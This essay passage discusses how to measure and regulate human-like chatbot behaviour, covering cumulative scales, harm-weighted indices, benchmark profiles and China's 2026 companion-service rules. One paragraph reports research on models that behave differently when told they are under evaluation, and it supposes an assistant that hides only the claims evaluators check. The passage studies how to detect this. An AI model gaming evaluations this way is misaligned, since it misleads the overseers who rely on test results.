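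Such differences between groups can be a sign of mixed dimensions. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall level of refusal and found that they still differed on some HarmBench items. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers instead matched the models on refusal of the relevant type of request. Real differences between the developers may remain, but many of the apparent ones probably came from using a total that mixed several dimensions. If claimed emotion seems unusually easy for companion apps, an evaluator should check whether it still does among products with the same level of emotional behaviour, rather than the same total score.

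A scale can also reveal when a model behaves differently under test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models, on certain items only, that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. These models then failed some easy items while passing harder ones. A statistic for improbable patterns flagged at least 80 per cent of such cases, but also 10 per cent of ordinary models. An assistant trained to suppress only the claims that evaluators usually check might show a similar pattern, such as claiming a childhood but no emotions. If the behaviours had no common order, however, ordinary chatbots would often produce that pattern too, and it would not be suspicious.

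### A single limit and a screening test

A regulator with a cumulative scale could set one limit, such as "nothing harder than claimed intention", to cover every behaviour above that point. Babel and colleagues propose levels that work this way. Without an order, the regulator could only limit the number of behaviours. A limit of three would allow Model B, which claims sentience and friendship, but ban a version of Model A that also said it shared the user's taste in films.

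Even a perfect cumulative scale would need separate evidence that rarer behaviours are more harmful, because it orders behaviours only by how rare they are. Validation is one of the most common behaviours in AnthroBench, so it would sit near the bottom of any scale and well below the limit, even though affirming a delusion can be dangerous. A chatbot's claim that it walked to the shop would sit high on the scale but might be harmless.

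Of all the uses of a scale, screening depends most on the order holding. Suppose a company wants to find replies that claim an emotion but checks only for claimed intentions, assuming that any reply that claims an emotion also claims an intention. Of the 100 invented replies used to illustrate Guttman's test, 28 claim an emotion, and 12 of those claim no intention, so the company would miss 43 per cent of the replies it wanted to find.

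The four behaviours together have a medium H of 0.48, but the H that matters here is the pair's, 0.33, which gives the miss rate directly:

share missed = (1 − H) × share of replies without the milder behaviour

Here that is 0.67 × 0.64, or 0.43. With an H of 0.5, which counts as strong by Mokken's rule of thumb, the company would still miss 32 per cent. To miss no more than 5 per cent, it would need an H of at least 0.92, so a scale that meets the usual standards can still be unsafe for screening.

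Choosing a more common behaviour does not help much. Checking for the word "I" would miss only 2 of the 28 emotional claims, but it would flag 88 of the 100 replies, so the company would have to read nearly all of them. If emotional claims matter, it is simpler to look for them directly.

### Indices that do not need one dimension

However, an index does not have to measure one thing. A fire inspector can add up points for blocked exits and faulty wiring without believing that a single hidden property of the building causes both. The total is useful because each fault makes a fire more likely or more deadly.

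Methodologists call this *formative* measurement, in which the items make up the quantity by definition. In *reflective* measurement, the quantity is a latent variable that causes the items. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes this causal view as typical of psychometrics, whereas AI benchmarks usually have the more practical aim of ranking models. Researchers normally treat Guttman, Mokken and Rasch scales as reflective.

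Reflective scales and formative indices need different evidence. *AI Cartography* (2026) recommends testing a benchmark composite by checking whether its parts are still related after accounting for the latent variable. This test suits a reflective scale, but a formative index could fail it without being any worse, because its items can be unrelated or even negatively related. Removing an item from a formative index because it correlates poorly with the rest would be a mistake, since the index might then no longer measure what it was built to measure, as would happen to the inspector's index of fire risk without the wiring check.

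A formative index of human-like behaviour would need weights based on harm. Suppose an evaluator gives pronouns a weight of 0, empathy 1, validation 2, and claimed sentience and claimed friendship 3 each. Model A then scores 3 and Model B scores 6, whereas a plain count gave them equal scores. For a service whose users are prone to delusions, the evaluator might raise the weight of validation to 6. Model A would then score 7, more than Model B's 6.

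These weights are invented, and real ones would be hard to justify. They cannot come from the discriminations in an item response model, because a behaviour can be very informative about a model's general human-likeness and still be harmless. They also cannot come from an experiment that switches every behaviour on at once, like the AnthroBench user study. Anthis and colleagues varied one behaviour at a time, which is the right design, but they measured readers' impressions rather than harm. An evaluator would need similar experiments that measure outcomes such as dependence or false beliefs. Those experiments would also have to test combinations, since empathy from a chatbot that claims to be a friend may have a larger effect than the sum of the two behaviours' separate effects.

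Until then, evaluators should publish their weights and show whether reasonable changes to them alter the ranking. They should also set separate limits for the most serious behaviours, because in a sum a low score on one item can offset a high score on another.

A formative index also lacks most of the benefits of a scale. Evaluators can use it to rank models by estimated risk and to set a single limit on that risk. But it gives no grounds for inferring one behaviour from another, so they cannot use it to build a short adaptive test or to compare models tested on different items.

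### What profiles cost

AnthroBench reports a profile, with a separate frequency for each behaviour. This avoids the equal-totals problem and stops common behaviours from hiding rare ones. Ibrahim and colleagues drew a second set of charts without first-person pronouns because the pronouns were so frequent that they could obscure more consequential behaviours. Stewart and colleagues found a similar problem in a widely used safety score, where three of the four datasets on harmful requests had average pass rates of 92 to 94 per cent. Those three datasets add to every model's total but do little to separate the models.

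The drawback of profiles is that they rarely give a clear winner. If the 14 behaviours were unrelated, one of two models would be lower on all of them only about once in 8,000 comparisons. The behaviours are partly related, so this would happen more often in practice, but in most pairs each model would still be higher on some behaviours and lower on others. Buyers and journalists who want a ranking will probably add up their own total. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that single-number dashboards make change easy to read but hide the measurement choices behind it. Change is harder to read in a profile, although the profile leaves more of those choices visible.

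Profiles also reduce statistical power. Fourteen separate tests give 14 chances of a false alarm, and the usual correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by 14. A study then needs about 80 per cent more conversations to have the same chance of detecting a given change in any one behaviour. A total can also detect small increases across many behaviours when none is large enough to detect alone. This helps a developer check whether last week's training made a model slightly more human-like.

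Without a single scale, limits are also harder to set. A regulator has to choose and defend a separate limit for each of the 14 behaviours, and a company can dispute them one at a time.

Subscales are a reasonable compromise where the data support them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation in models' estimated abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77 per cent. They then built three tests of 25 items each, which together used less than 2 per cent of the original questions. If emotional claims and claims to autonomy each formed a scale, evaluators could rank models on each with a short test and report any behaviour that fitted neither scale on its own. If evaluators reported four category scores instead of 14 figures, one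 model would score lower than the other on all four in about one comparison in eight, even if the categories were unrelated.

But the subscales have to come from data, and AnthroBench's four categories do not. Averaging the behaviours in each category could still give two models the same score when they behave differently, for example when one claims a friendship and the other offers validation.

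### China's rules on human-like services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, regulate human-like chatbots without measuring how human-like they are. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and education unless they provide such interaction.

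The word "ongoing" refers to a relationship over time, so an evaluator could not tell whether the Measures apply by counting behaviours in single replies. The Measures probably cover a companion that comforts the same lonely user every night, even if it never claims a feeling, but probably do not cover an office assistant that once claims to be sad.

Most of the prohibitions depend on harm. Providers must not encourage self-harm, emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or cater to them so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Fines are also higher when a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. One important ban depends on the user's age, since providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

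Under these rules, the equal totals of Model A and Model B are irrelevant, because each decision depends on a particular behaviour, its effect and the user. Model A makes no claims about itself beyond the pronoun "I", but its constant validation could break the rule on excessive catering if it made users dependent. The rules do not ban Model B's claim to be sentient in itself, but the provider must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. Model B's claim of friendship might be a problem if the user is 15 and regulators treat the friendship as a virtual intimate relationship.

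Some duties do not concern the chatbot's wording. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a reminder about usage time after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder can be a pop-up window, so a benchmark that scored only the model's replies could not detect whether a company complied.

Regulators could in principle use a validated scale to decide which smaller services to examine more closely. Article 3 of the Measures calls for supervision by category and grade, but the Measures define no grades of human-likeness. Their numerical thresholds are based on popularity. A provider must submit a safety assessment at launch and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Before using a scale to select smaller services, regulators would need to show that services higher on it cause more harm.

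The rules' present wording leaves companies to judge what counts as "ongoing" or "excessive", and some have withdrawn whole features. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba began removing user-created agents from their chatbots before the rules took effect. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that a third platform, Yuanbao, announced it would suspend its agent features. A clear numerical limit might have allowed the companies to keep the milder agents, though they may have had other reasons for removing them.

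The European Union's AI Act raises a similar difficulty for a limit based on levels. Babel and colleagues consider their top level legally questionable because the Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and harm their autonomy. But the ban depends on a technique's effect on people, so a claim of emotion could be lawful in one product and unlawful in another.

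A company that has to comply with the Chinese rules would find a short profile more useful than a total. The profile could report how often the chatbot validates users who show signs of dependence, how often it plays a romantic partner for users it should have identified as minors, and how often it fails to respond properly to talk of suicide. The company would want each of these figures even if all three behaviours formed one scale.
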